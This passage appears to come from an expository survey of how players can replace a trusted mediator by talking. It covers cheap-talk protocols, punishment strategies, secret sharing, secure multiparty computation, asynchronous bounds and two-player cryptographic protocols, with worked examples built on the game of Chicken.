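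Suppose row might be driving a car or a truck. As in Vida and Forges's scheme for two players, row would announce its type only in code. The other players would already hold advice for both code words, scrambled so that only the driver it is meant for can read it. They would pass on only the advice for the word row announced, so row would never see the advice for the type it didn't report.

In Forges's version, some of the talk takes place before the players learn their types. Gerardi later showed that all of it can take place afterward, which matters because people seldom meet to arrange codes before they have private information.

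Forges called the construction a universal mechanism. In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev and Joseph Halpern use "universal" for talk whose rules don't depend on the players' payoffs. Four players can always replace a mediator with such talk, without a special punishment strategy. Three players can't in general, so they have to know something about one another's payoffs before they can choose a protocol.

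### Three players and a punishment

Suppose Bob leaves and Ann alone sends the lists. *Correlation with Forwarding* (Chen, 2023) gives the third player, here Ann, a payoff of 0.1 if both drivers swerve, 5 if they crash and 0 otherwise. Ann averages 1/30 from the three cards. But she can raise her average to 1.73 by sending both drivers lists with "straight" next to 1. Each list looks normal on its own, and the drivers crash with probability 1/3.

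Bárány used a similar game to show that three players can't always replace a mediator. In his version, Ann gets nothing unless the drivers crash, so no punishment can leave her worse off than honesty does. Gerardi points out that Bárány's proof assumes a finite set of possible messages, and that Forges showed how to reach the same equilibrium with a continuum of messages. Abraham and colleagues proved a stronger negative result, that without a punishment strategy, talk in some three-player games can't even come close to what a mediator achieves.

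Chen's version has a punishment, which is to toss a coin between the two outcomes in which one driver goes straight. This gives each driver 4.5 and Ann nothing, so all three do worse than with the cards. The threat is credible because both outcomes are Nash equilibria.

A method that Chen credits to a 1998 paper by the economist Elchanan Ben-Porath uses such a threat. After each deal, the players hold a joint lottery to decide whether to open all their messages. If they open them and the messages conflict, they carry out the punishment. If the messages agree, they deal again. If the messages stay unopened, the talk ends and they play.

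If the players open at least 51 deals in 52 on average, Ann can't gain by sending false lists, because (1/52) × 1.73 is no more than the 1/30 she gets from honesty. The players don't need to identify the liar, since the punishment hurts everyone. A driver who dislikes the advice has no reason to disrupt the check either, because doing so would get the driver 4.5 instead of the 5 expected from a new deal. However, the conversation is long, taking 52 deals on average with no upper limit.

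Ben-Porath's *Cheap talk in games with incomplete information* (2003) made a much broader claim, about games with three or more players in which every combination of types has positive probability. Players can send private messages and make public announcements. Suppose the game has a Nash equilibrium that gives every type of every player a lower expected payoff than some communication equilibrium does. The paper claimed that if the communication equilibrium's probabilities are rational numbers, the players can reach it by talking, in a sequential equilibrium, which rules out empty threats.

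### Why a deadline breaks the threat

Ben-Porath's protocol had a fixed maximum number of rounds. Abraham and colleagues proved that no protocol with a fixed maximum can work for all three-player games, even when a punishment is available.

Their counterexample is a game in which three players each hold a share of a secret, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One share reveals nothing, but any two reveal the secret, much as two points determine a straight line. Each player then names 0 or 1. A player who is wrong gets −3. A player who is right gets 1 if everyone is right and 2 if somebody else is wrong. Each player therefore wants to learn the secret and would prefer that the others not learn it.

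A mediator can collect the shares and tell everybody the secret if the shares are consistent, or "0" if they aren't. An honest player gets 1. A player who sends a false share has to guess. Guessing 1 gives it 2 half the time and −3 otherwise, an average of −½, and guessing 0 is worse.

Now suppose the players talk instead, and the talk always ends by a certain round. There must be a first round by the end of which all three are certain to know the secret. Before then, at least one of them, say player 1, might not know it. In that round, one of the other two can send a message it would have sent if the secret had been different, chosen to fit everything player 1 has heard so far. The liar still receives the messages sent to it, so it learns the secret and always gets at least 1. Player 1 will sometimes be wrong, and then the liar gets 2.

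Before that round, the others could punish a liar by all naming 0, which would leave the liar to guess the secret. Once the liar knows the secret, the same punishment gives it 1 if the secret is 0, which does it no harm, and 2 if the secret is 1, which rewards it.

This argument no longer applies if the length of the talk is random. Abraham and colleagues show that three players with a punishment strategy can reach in Nash equilibrium what a mediator achieves, and that the expected number of rounds doesn't grow with the stakes. They conclude that Ben-Porath's statement was right, although his protocol couldn't work. But their theorem, unlike his, doesn't require sequential rationality. According to *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023), Ben-Porath's 2021 correction repairs his proof with a minor change, but only for four or more players. Together, these results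 support the original claim in full for four or more players, but for three players they support only a version that allows empty threats.

### Letters that nobody can forge

Chen gives three players another option, which is to sign their messages. In Chicken with Ann as the third player, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Row and Ann draw row's move by a joint lottery, with a probability of 1/3 for "straight".
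2. Row writes two signed letters to column and gives them to Ann. If row is going straight, both say "swerve". Otherwise, one says "swerve" and the other says "straight". The letters carry numbers, in an order that row and Ann have also drawn by lottery.
3. Column and Ann draw a number, and Ann hands column the letter with that number.

The three outcomes are again equally likely. Row doesn't know which letter column received, and column doesn't know what the other letter said. Ann can't forge a letter or hand over the wrong one, and she can check that row wrote the right pair. So the players will detect any lie immediately and can respond with the coin toss that gives Ann nothing.

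Ann learns both drivers' moves, which would be a problem if she also had a move to make. For that case, Chen uses a longer exchange of letters that hides the moves from her but catches lies only with high probability. This exchange works for any correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities that gives every player strictly more than some average of Nash equilibria. The talk has a fixed length, which doesn't conflict with the result of Abraham and colleagues because Chen's players have no private information at the start.

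### Five players and no threats

Bárány's and Forges's protocols can depend on threats that the players wouldn't carry out. Gerardi points out that holding a liar to its lowest payoff may require the others to act against their own interests, and that a player who notices a lie may prefer not to report it, for instance because the punishment would hurt that player too.

In Gerardi's solution, three players send every message. Suppose a third bystander, Cleo, joins Ann and Bob. Ann reads her assignment to Bob and Cleo together, and all three send lists to the drivers. If Ann's list differs from the other two lists, the drivers follow the majority. Ann gains nothing by lying, so the players don't need alarms, records or punishments, and they can even talk by word of mouth.

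Each message has three senders and a receiver, so a fifth player is needed to keep anything private. The full protocol is harder to construct when every player has a move. In Bárány's scheme, two random choices determine the card, and no player may know both. With five players, if three had to know enough to send each message, at least one player would know both choices. Gerardi instead makes the card depend on four random choices.

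Gerardi proves that five or more players can reach every correlated equilibrium whose probabilities are rational in this way, using a sequential equilibrium with a fixed number of rounds. In games with private information, they can reach every communication equilibrium whose probabilities are rational, provided every combination of types is possible. If the payoffs and the probabilities of the types are also rational, this covers all correlated and communication equilibria. If some combinations of types are impossible, even a mediator may be unable to avoid empty threats, as the example with red and blue types showed.

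Gerardi's method needs no punishment, so unlike Ben-Porath's, it also works for equilibria that give some player less than any Nash equilibrium would. Laclau and colleagues later reduced the number of players required from five to four. Majority voting assumes there is only one liar, since Ann and Bob could outvote Cleo if they lied together.

### Public information and missing channels

Three players are enough if they never have private information about the game itself. In *Communication, correlation and cheap-talk in games with public information*, Heller, Solan and Tomala (2012) show that talk among at least three players can produce every communication equilibrium payoff in games with several stages where all the players have the same information at each point. Examples are repeated games in which everybody sees every past move, and stochastic games, in which the moves also affect what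 game comes next. The result does not cover the game about the secret, because the players in that game start with private shares.

Players may also be unable to talk to one another directly. Suppose South wants to send North a number m from 0 to 9 but can only reach West and East. South picks a random number r from 0 to 9, gives r to West, and gives East the remainder when m − r is divided by 10. West and East pass their numbers on, and North adds them and keeps the last digit, which is m. Neither West nor East learns anything about m, because each sees only a random digit.

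Bárány and Füredi use this kind of splitting to show that a network allows a fair deal of cards if and only if it stays connected when any one player leaves. If one player's departure would cut the network in two, everything that passes between the two sides goes through that player, who could work out which cards each side holds.

Splitting a message keeps it secret but doesn't guarantee that it arrives intact, since West could pass on a false digit without North noticing. Bárány and Füredi's players check for cheating after the game, when everyone reveals their random choices. That may be soon enough for poker players who haven't yet settled their debts, but it's too late to prevent a crash between two drivers.

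## Protecting the talk against coalitions, faults and delays

Among three senders, two honest ones can outvote one liar, but one honest sender can't outvote two liars who work together. Coalitions can also break an equilibrium that no single player can gain by leaving. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* gives an example in which each of n players chooses 0 or 1. If at most one player chooses 1, everybody gets 0. If two or more do, each of them gets 1 and everybody else gets −1. Everybody choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches alone still gets 0, but two players who switch together get 1 each.

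### Coalitions and unpredictable players

An equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating together. Every Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient, but the equilibrium in which all players choose 0 is not 2-resilient. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) uses a strict version, in which an equilibrium fails if even one member of the coalition gains. This covers a player who has hijacked other computers on a network, or who threatens or bribes the other members. A milder version counts only deviations from which every member gains. In both versions, members may share their private information, so one member can use what another knows.

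Some players may also ignore their incentives. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Gnutella, a file-sharing network where sharing brought users no benefit and some legal risk. Almost 70% of users shared nothing, as one would expect, but the top 1% of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses.

An equilibrium is (k,t)-robust if a group of up to t players can't lower anyone else's payoff, whatever they do, and no coalition of up to k other players can gain by deviating, even with the first group's help. Suppose, for example, that everyone chooses 0 in equilibrium and that one unpredictable player who chooses 1 hurts nobody. If a second player could then gain by also choosing 1, the equilibrium isn't (1,1)-robust.

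In Chicken with three equally likely cards, a driver who always goes straight cuts the other's average payoff from 5 to 4/3. Replacing the mediator with talk can't fix this, because the equilibrium is vulnerable even with the mediator. The results below give conditions only for replacing a mediator whose equilibrium is already robust.

### Sharing a secret

The main tool is a method of secret sharing that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose a dealer wants to split the secret number 3 among four players. All arithmetic is modulo 7, which means that only the remainder after division by 7 counts. The dealer picks a random line whose value at x = 0 is the secret, say 3 + 2x, and privately gives each player one point on it:

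| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share** | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A player with only one share learns nothing about the secret. Player 1 knows that the line has the value 5 at x = 1, but each of the seven possible secrets fits exactly one such line, and the dealer was equally likely to choose any slope. Players 1 and 2 can find the secret by combining their shares. The line goes from 5 at x = 1 to 0 at x = 2, so its slope is −5, which is 2 modulo 7, and the secret, its value at x = 0, is 5 − 2 = 3.

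Now suppose player 3 reports 6 instead of 2. The other three shares still lie on one line. No other line can pass through three of the four reported points, because it would have to include two true ones, and those already fix the line. The players can therefore still recover the secret. If player 4 were missing, the three pairs of reported shares would give the secrets 3, 1 and 2, and the players couldn't tell which was correct.

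To guard against k liars, the dealer replaces the line with a random polynomial of degree k. Any k shares then reveal nothing about the secret, and any k + 1 recover it. The players look for 2k + 1 shares that fit one polynomial. At most k of those are false, so at least k + 1 are true, which is enough to determine the right polynomial. The players can be sure of finding 2k + 1 such shares only if there are more than 3k players.

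The dealer may be dishonest too and hand out shares that fit no polynomial of the right degree. Verifiable secret sharing lets the players check the shares without learning the secret.

### Computing with shares

Secure multiparty computation lets players calculate with numbers that none of them can see. Suppose a second dealer shares the secret 1 using the line 1 + 4x, which gives the shares 5, 2, 6 and 3. To add the two secrets, each player adds its own two shares. The results, 3, 2, 1 and 0, lie on the line 4 + 6x, whose value at x = 0 is 4, the sum of the secrets.

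Multiplication takes more work. If each player multiplies its two shares, the results are 4, 0, 5 and 5. These lie on the curve 3 + x², whose value at zero is the correct product, 3. But recovering the product now takes three shares, and each further multiplication would raise that number again.

The players can get back to a line with a formula for the value of such a curve at zero, which is three times the first share, minus three times the second, plus the third. Here that is 12 − 0 + 5 = 17, or 3 modulo 7. Players 1, 2 and 3 each share out their own product using a new random line, and every player combines the three pieces it receives with the same formula. The resulting shares lie on a random line whose value at zero is 3. The full protocol also checks for players who share out a false product.

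Any rule with finitely many inputs and outputs can be built from additions and multiplications. For example, if each driver in Chicken reports 1 for a truck and 0 for a car, the product of the reports is 1 only if both are driving trucks. The players can therefore carry out a mediator's rule themselves:

1. Each player shares out its type and a random whole number from 1 to N. If a player shares nothing, the others use default values.
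2. The players add the random numbers modulo N, still in shares, and use the result to compute shares of everyone's advice.
3. Each player sends every other player its share of that player's advice.
4. Each player reconstructs its own advice and follows it.

Nobody sees the draw and, as in a jointly controlled lottery, one honest player is enough to make it unbiased. Row receives shares only of row's own move. The procedure is also fair in the cryptographers' sense, because a coalition of up to k players who dislike their advice can't stop the others from receiving theirs. At least 2k + 1 honest players remain to supply shares.

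The probabilities have to be rational, as with Bárány's deck of cards. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (Wang, 2025) proposes a finite conversation for irrational probabilities, but it needs at least five players and protects only against players who deviate alone.

Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson published the underlying protocol in 1988. They were concerned with faulty computers and didn't consider payoffs. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* points out that their result is still stronger than the later ones by Bárány and Forges, which protect only against players who deviate alone.

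### How many players it takes

Abraham and colleagues found in 2006 that players with better tools need fewer honest participants. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* extended their results to the following list. In it, broadcast means a channel on which everybody is sure to hear the same message. A public-key infrastructure is a trusted directory that players use to check one another's digital signatures. "Small error" means that players can come as close as they like to the mediator's equilibrium but may not match it exactly.

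| n must exceed | What the players need | Result | Fewest players for k = 1, t = 0 | Fewest players for k = 1, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3k + 3t** | Private channels only | Exact | 4 | 7 |
| **2k + 3t** | Punishment strategy, known payoffs | Exact | 3 | 6 |
| **2k + 2t** | Broadcast | Small error | 3 | 5 |
| **k + 3t** | Cryptography | Small error | 2 | 5 |
| **k + t** | Cryptography, public-key infrastructure | Small error | 2 | 3 |

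The first four thresholds are the best possible in general. At or below each one, there is a game in which players with those tools can't replace the mediator, though they may still manage it in other games.

A punishment strategy reduces the number of players needed by k because detecting a lie takes fewer shares than correcting it. To recover a secret that k + t players can't read, the players need k + t + 1 shares, plus two for each lie they must correct and one for each lie they only need to detect. They must correct the lies of the t unpredictable players, who may not care about punishment. If they can punish, they only need to detect the lies of the k rational players. This reduces the total from 3k + 3t + 1 to 2k + 3t + 1. In the example with shares modulo 7, three players can tell that somebody has lied but not who, which is enough if the punishment hurts all of them.

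The players also need to know one another's payoffs to decide how long to talk. Abraham and colleagues' 2006 method for sharing a secret among rational players shows why. In each round, a mediator gives the players new shares, which encode the real secret with probability α and otherwise encode zero, which everyone knows is not the secret. The players then exchange shares simultaneously, and if anybody fails to send one, they all stop for good. The players can later replace the mediator with secure computation.

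Suppose a player gets 4 if everybody learns the secret, 10 if only that player does, and 0 if nobody does. A player who withholds its share gets 10 with probability α and 0 otherwise, so it has no reason to withhold as long as α is at most 2/5. The talk then takes at least two and a half rounds on average. If learning the secret alone were worth 100, α would have to be at most 1/25, and the talk would take at least 25 rounds on average.

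### A lower bound from Byzantine agreement

Several of the lower bounds come from a problem in distributed computing called Byzantine agreement. Each computer starts with a bit, 0 or 1, and some may be faulty in any way. The honest ones must all choose the same bit, and if they all started with the same bit, they must choose that one.

If one of three computers may be faulty, no method can guarantee that the other two choose the same bit, and that they choose their starting bit if they shared one. Suppose a method did work for A, B and C. We could then arrange two copies of each in a circle, in the order A, B, C, A, B, C, start the first three with 0 and the last three with 1, and have each follow the method with its two neighbors. Any two neighbors would receive the same messages as if they were working with a single faulty computer that imitated the other four, so the guarantee would apply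 to them. The second and third computers both start with 0, so the third must choose 0. The fourth and fifth both start with 1, so the fourth must choose 1. But the third and fourth are also neighbors, so they must choose the same bit, which is impossible.

*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* turns this into a game. Each of three players holds a random bit and either goes out or stays in and names a bit. The players succeed if at least two stay in and name the same bit, which must match their own bits if those are equal. If they succeed, the players who stayed in and named that bit get 1 and the others get 0. If they fail, players who went out get 16 and players who stayed in get 0.

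A mediator can collect the bits and tell everyone the majority. Two honest players are then enough for success, so a player who goes out alone gets 0 instead of 1. Without the mediator, the players would need a method for Byzantine agreement. In any conversation with a finite average length, at least one player can make agreement fail with probability 1/6 or more. If that player goes out and does this, it averages at least 16/6, or about 2.7, which is more than the 1 it gets by being honest. The game is contrived, since all three would get 16 if they went out together, but it is enough to prove the earlier result that three players without a punishment strategy can't always come close to what a mediator achieves.

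If the players could sign their messages, a liar couldn't imitate the others, so the argument about the table would fail. This is why the values in the table of thresholds change so much with a public-key infrastructure.

### After somebody has lied

The thresholds guarantee only a Nash equilibrium, which need not be sequentially rational. Suppose four players each name a number from 1 to 4, and everyone gets 0 if the four name at least three different numbers, and 1 otherwise. If a mediator deals them the four numbers in random order, nobody can gain by disobeying alone. Now suppose the players deal the numbers by talking instead, and one of them receives contradictory messages. If that player suspects that two of the others have ended up with the same number, it would rather guess a number that one of them holds than name its own.

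*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* proves that more than 3k players can reach, without a mediator, every k-resilient sequential equilibrium with rational probabilities that they could reach with one. The proof assigns "paranoid" beliefs to every coalition of up to k players. The members believe that anyone who deviated lied only to them, and that the lies were random and carried no information. They therefore expect everyone else to complete the computation correctly, so their best choice is to follow the advice they receive.

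Sequential equilibrium requires such beliefs to come from small mistakes, so the proof makes early lies far less likely than late ones. Otherwise, a player who received four contradictory messages might put them down to a single early lie, told to somebody else who then passed on the consequences in good faith. Because late lies are far more likely, the player instead concludes that four people have just lied to it. The theory allows these beliefs, but real players would have little reason to hold them, as with the free pass in Sugaya and Wolitzky's example. It is also an open question whether a credible punishment would make fewer than 3k + 1 players enough, as it does for Nash equilibrium.

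### When silence might be delay

So far the players have talked in rounds, which let them know when a message was missing. On the internet, a message can take much longer than expected. Computer scientists often study the extreme case, in which every message eventually arrives but may take arbitrarily long. A player who hears nothing from another then can't tell whether that player is refusing to speak or the message is still on its way.

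If k players may stay silent forever, the others can't wait for more than n − k shares. But the missing shares may belong to honest players with slow connections, in which case k of the shares that did arrive may be false. That leaves n − 2k true shares, and the players need at least 2k + 1, so n must be greater than 4k. In the example modulo 7, four players who can't wait for the last share have only three shares to work with, and one lie leaves them with three possible secrets. Five players can wait for four shares, which are enough to recover the secret despite one lie.

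*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* shows that more than 4k players are also enough for sequential equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues proved in 2018 that more than 4k + 4t players can replace a mediator whose equilibrium is (k,t)-robust. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) proves that no smaller number is enough in general. If the players accept a small error, more than 3k + 3t are enough. With a suitable punishment and known payoffs, the threshold is 3k + 4t for an exact result and 2k + 3t with a small error.

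Delays also limit what a mediator can do. Suppose a mediator gives a prize to the player whose message arrives first. If the network happens to deliver messages sooner for players who send two, everybody will want to send two. Since nobody can assign reliable probabilities to delays, these papers require an equilibrium to hold however the network behaves. So the players' expected payoffs in equilibrium can't depend on the delays. If they did, there would be some possible network in which a player could gain by sending extra messages, because doing so would change the delays in that player's favor.

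The talk may also never end, because players wait for a message that nobody sent or exchange messages forever. One way to determine their moves is to have the rules of the game set a default move for each player. Another, from Aumann and Hart, is to have each player leave a will that specifies its move if it never makes one. Honest players can put the punishment in their wills, so that it falls on anyone who blocks the talk by staying silent. This works only if the honest players either all finish or all get stuck, since those who finish won't carry out the punishment. Default moves deter silence in this way only if they happen to be a punishment.

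In practice, someone would have to execute the wills and decide whether the talk had stopped permanently or was only delayed, which the players can't tell.

### What the players still have to trust

All these methods require private channels. An eavesdropper who read enough of the shares could work out every secret, including the advice.

The players must also know who sent each message, and that different names belong to different people. On a blockchain, for example, one person can hold several identities. If one person secretly controls two of the four players in the modulo 7 example, that person can combine the two players' shares and read every secret without any honest player noticing.

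Players who rely on signatures have to trust whoever runs the directory of keys, because someone who got a false key listed under another player's name could sign messages as that player. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* acknowledges that this shifts the players' trust from the mediator to the key system. It argues that this may still suit groups on the internet, whose alliances change too quickly for them to find and hire a mediator each time.

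## Cryptographic protocols for two players

*Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) describes a game in which one player picks a secret number x and announces f(x), where the function f is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second player wins by naming x. In standard game theory the second player always wins, because f(x) determines x. If the players have ordinary computers and x is long enough, the second player almost never wins.

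Limits on players' computing power offer a way around the proof that two players can't replace a mediator by talking, because one player can send information that the other can't read. Dodis and colleagues used this in 2000 to prove that two players can reach the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium by talking, if secure two-party computation is possible. The result is a computational Nash equilibrium, in which both players use programs that run in a reasonable time and neither can gain more than a negligible amount, such as the gain from a lucky guess at a key, by switching to another such program.

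### Dealing the cards in code

Dodis and colleagues call the central task correlated element selection. Both players know a list of pairs of moves, and they must pick a pair at random so that each player learns only their own move. In Chicken, the list is the three cards. The players need a code whose messages anyone can disguise without being able to read them. A method by the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali has this property, and it works even with tiny numbers.

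Row picks two primes, 3 and 11, and announces only their product, 33. All arithmetic is modulo 33. To encode "swerve", a player squares a random number that has no factor in common with 33. To encode "straight", it doubles such a square. The possible codes are:

- 1, 4, 16, 25 and 31 for "swerve";
- 2, 8, 17, 29 and 32 for "straight".

Row decodes each code by dividing it by 3. A remainder of 1 means "swerve" and 2 means "straight". If the primes have hundreds of digits, no published method lets an ordinary computer quickly tell the codes for the two moves apart unless it has the primes. But anyone can multiply a code by a random square, which turns it into a random code for the same move.

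The drivers can now deal the cards:

1. Row shuffles the cards, encodes both drivers' moves on each and sends column the list.
2. Column picks a position at random, disguises row's coded move at that position and sends it back.
3. Row decodes it to learn its own move. It then tells column how it encoded each of column's moves.
4. Column checks these codes and reads its own move at the position it picked.

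Row's list might look like this, although column sees only the codes:

| Position | Card | Row's move | Column's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Both swerve | 31 | 4 |
| **2** | Only column goes straight | 16 | 29 |
| **3** | Only row goes straight | 8 | 25 |

Suppose column picks position 2. It multiplies 16 by the random square 25 and sends the result, 4 modulo 33. Row decodes this as "swerve" but can't tell whether it came from position 1 or 2. Row then reveals that column's moves in positions 1, 2 and 3 are "swerve", "straight" and "swerve", and that it squared 2, 8 and 5 to encode them. Column confirms that twice 8² is 29 modulo 33 and goes straight. If column had picked position 1, it would have read "swerve" and been unable to tell that position from position 3.

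Either driver could cheat. Row could fill the list with three copies of the card that favors it. Column could ignore the list, send its own code for "swerve", and then go straight while row obeyed. Each therefore has to give a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it followed the rules without revealing anything else, including the shuffle or the chosen position.

Row can prove that its list is genuine by making a second shuffled and encoded list. Column tosses a coin to decide whether row must decode the second list or show how to turn the first list into it. If the first list is false, row can't do both, so column detects the cheating with probability at least one half. After 40 repetitions, each with a new second list, row's chance of going undetected is less than one in a trillion.

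The exchange takes five messages. For a list of n pairs and a security level k, it requires about 3nk/2 disguising operations, or about 180 for the three cards with k = 40.

Unequal probabilities take more work. The drivers can list a card more than once, as in Bárány's deck, but a card with a probability of one in a million would need a list of about a million entries. Vanessa Teague found a more efficient method in 2004, although in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of binary digits in the probabilities. In *Efficient Correlated Action Selection*, Atallah, Blanton and colleagues (2007) made the work proportional to the number of pairs times the number of digits. For three pairs and 20 digits, that is 60 instead of about a million. In the simplest version of their method, the players jointly draw a number that neither of them knows, then search encrypted running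 totals of the probabilities to find the pair it falls on. For equal probabilities, Atallah and colleagues still recommend the protocol from 2000.

### Quitting after bad news

Row learns its move in step 3, before column does. If the move is "swerve", row may prefer to stop the protocol there. Dodis and Rabin explain that when one of two parties may be dishonest, standard secure computation guarantees correct results and privacy, but not fairness.

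Dodis and colleagues deter quitting with a minimax punishment, which holds the quitter to the lowest payoff the other player can force. In Chicken, the column player deters quitting by threatening to go straight.

This punishment works after any advice in any correlated equilibrium. A player who obeys is making a best reply to some mixture of the other player's moves. The punisher picks the mixture against which the best reply earns the least, so a quitter can't expect to earn more than by obeying.

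Dodis and colleagues acknowledge that, as in Bárány's protocol, carrying out the threat may also hurt the punisher. A player who doubts that the punisher would carry it out may quit the protocol to test the threat.

Gradwohl and colleagues found that subgame perfection, a standard form of sequential rationality, is too strict for cryptography because, for any particular coded message, some program already contains the answer and does better than an honest player who has to guess. Instead, they define empty threats directly. A player faces an empty threat if it could gain by deviating, given that play from then on contains no empty threats.

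Their protocol lets players who speak in turn toss a coin to choose between Nash equilibria. Suppose one equilibrium gives player 1 a payoff of 7 and player 2 a payoff of 2, and another gives them the reverse. Player 1 sends a random bit in a code that it can later open but not change. Player 2 announces a bit, player 1 opens the code, and the equilibrium depends on whether the sum of the bits is even or odd. If player 1 has lost, it might refuse to open the code. The players then use whichever Nash equilibrium is worst for player 1, so refusing gets it no more than losing would. The threat of this punishment is credible because the punishment is a Nash equilibrium.

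The coded bit replaces the simultaneous announcements of a jointly controlled lottery. Without the coded bit, players who speak in turn can reach only payoffs that Nash equilibria already match or beat, according to *On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games*. But the protocol of Gradwohl and colleagues covers only those averages of Nash equilibria that no other such average beats for both players, so it can't give the drivers in Chicken an average of 5 each.

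### When no credible threat is strong enough

The same kind of punishment can support some better outcomes. Hubáček and colleagues show that players can reach a correlated equilibrium without empty threats if, after any advice, each player expects at least as much as in their worst Nash equilibrium. The three cards in Chicken meet this condition, because a driver expects at least 4 after any advice and gets 2 in their worst Nash equilibrium. Hubáček and colleagues also prove that players can reach only payoffs produced by a correlated equilibrium that meets this condition.

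Dodis and colleagues had written that their result extends to subgame perfect equilibrium for every "interesting" correlated equilibrium. Hubáček and colleagues found games, with four or more moves per player, in which both players would like a mediator's help but no conversation can provide it without an empty threat. This game has the same structure as theirs:

| | Left | Center | Right | Out |
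|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 8 | 8, 3 | −10, −10 | 2, 2 |
| **Middle** | −10, −10 | 3, 8 | 3, 7 | 2, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 8, 0 | −10, −10 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose Out and get 4 each. A mediator can instead draw, with equal probability, one of the six outcomes in which neither player chooses Out and nobody gets −10. Both players are willing to obey, and each averages 4.5. But the row player gets only 3 whenever it hears "Middle".

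Suppose the players replace the mediator with a protocol and row quits at that point. Column could punish row by choosing at random among Left, Center and Right. Row's best reply would then be Out, which would give each player 2. But column would rather choose Out, expecting row to do the same, and get 4. Row can foresee this, so it quits every time it hears "Middle". Every correlated equilibrium of this game other than the Nash equilibrium sometimes tells row to play Middle, which never pays it more than 3. The players therefore can't get more than 4 each without relying on an empty threat.

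Letting column learn its advice first removes the incentive to quit, but it doesn't stop row from revealing its own advice. Column expects at least 4 after any advice, so it has no reason to quit, and by the time row hears "Middle", column already has its advice. But row can still send column its entire record of the conversation. Once row's advice is no longer secret, the players are back to choosing a Nash equilibrium, which means Out for both. Releasing the advice to both players bit by bit doesn't help either, because row can send its record after the last bit. Hubáček and colleagues leave open whether a realistic model could rule out such disclosures. Another possible remedy is a punishment from outside the game, such as the loss of a deposit in *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*.

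### Advice that its recipient can't read

Hubáček and Park (2014), in *Cryptographically Blinded Games*, reach coarse correlated equilibria by giving players advice they can't read, so that they can't quit because of what it says. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player is willing to promise obedience before hearing its advice, provided the others promise too. A player who refuses hears nothing and has to choose a move on its own. An example is the game by Moulin and Vial in which commitment raises each player's payoff from 3 to 4.

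In the protocol, the players jointly draw a combination of moves, and each receives its own move in encrypted form. They then play a "blinded" version of the game, in which the moves are encrypted. In the game above, row would compare an average of 4.5 from taking part with the 4 it gets if both choose Out, and it would never learn that its move was Middle in time to act on it. Hubáček and Park prove that every coarse correlated equilibrium has a Nash equilibrium of the extended game with the same payoffs. With four or more players and private channels, the result holds without limits on computing power.

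Someone still has to turn the encrypted moves into real ones. Hubáček and Park use a weak kind of mediator, whose actions anyone can verify and whose output doesn't affect the players' choices. This seems practical for an online market that accepts sealed orders, but not for two drivers who steer their own cars.

### How much cryptography it takes

Players who speak in turn can toss a coin to choose between Nash equilibria using only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Hubáček and colleagues show that in some games one-way functions are also necessary. Players may need oblivious transfer to do better than any average of Nash equilibria. In its simplest form, a sender transmits a bit that arrives half the time, and the sender doesn't find out whether it did. Oblivious transfer is enough for two players to compute any function securely, but cryptographers believe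 that it requires a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions.

Hubáček and colleagues use another version of Chicken to prove that it is needed. If both drivers swerve, each gets 15, and if they crash, both get nothing. If only one swerves, that driver gets 6 and the other gets 21. The three equally likely cards give each driver an average of 14. A driver told to swerve gets (15 + 6)/2 = 10.5 by obeying and (21 + 0)/2 = 10.5 by going straight. If the conversation gave this driver even a slight clue that the other would swerve, going straight would be better. A conversation that gives both drivers 14 must therefore reveal to each driver only that driver's own move.

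Any such conversation also provides oblivious transfer. The drivers can run it twice without playing the game, and start again unless row hears "swerve" once and "straight" once. The bit that row sends is which of the two runs gave it "swerve". In the run where row heard "straight", column must have heard "swerve". In the run where row heard "swerve", column heard "straight" half the time, and if so it knows the bit. Otherwise column heard "swerve" twice and learns nothing about the bit. Row can't tell whether column learned it.

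Hubáček and colleagues conjecture that players need oblivious transfer to reach any payoffs that are not an average of Nash equilibrium payoffs. They proved this only for conversations that reveal nothing beyond the advice. In the original Chicken, a driver told to swerve strictly prefers to obey when the three cards are equally likely, so a conversation could leak a little information and still work, which makes the general case harder to prove.

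### Private information and costly computing

The economists Amparo Urbano and José Vila also studied players with limited computing power. In 2002 they proposed a protocol for two-player games without private information. Teague criticized it in *Problems With Coordination in Two-Player Games* (2008), and Hubáček and colleagues regard it as flawed. In 2004 Urbano and Vila extended their approach to games with private information, using a conversation with a fixed number of rounds.

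No fixed number of rounds is enough in general, as Vida and Forges's game with two bits shows. Encryption doesn't help there, because the player who sends the last message can still send a useless one.

All these protocols assume that computation up to some limit doesn't reduce a player's payoff. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) gives an example in which a person wins $2 for correctly saying whether a large number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for declining to answer. Under standard theory, the person should work out the answer, however long the number is. Most people would take the $1 once working out the answer took more effort than the extra dollar was worth.

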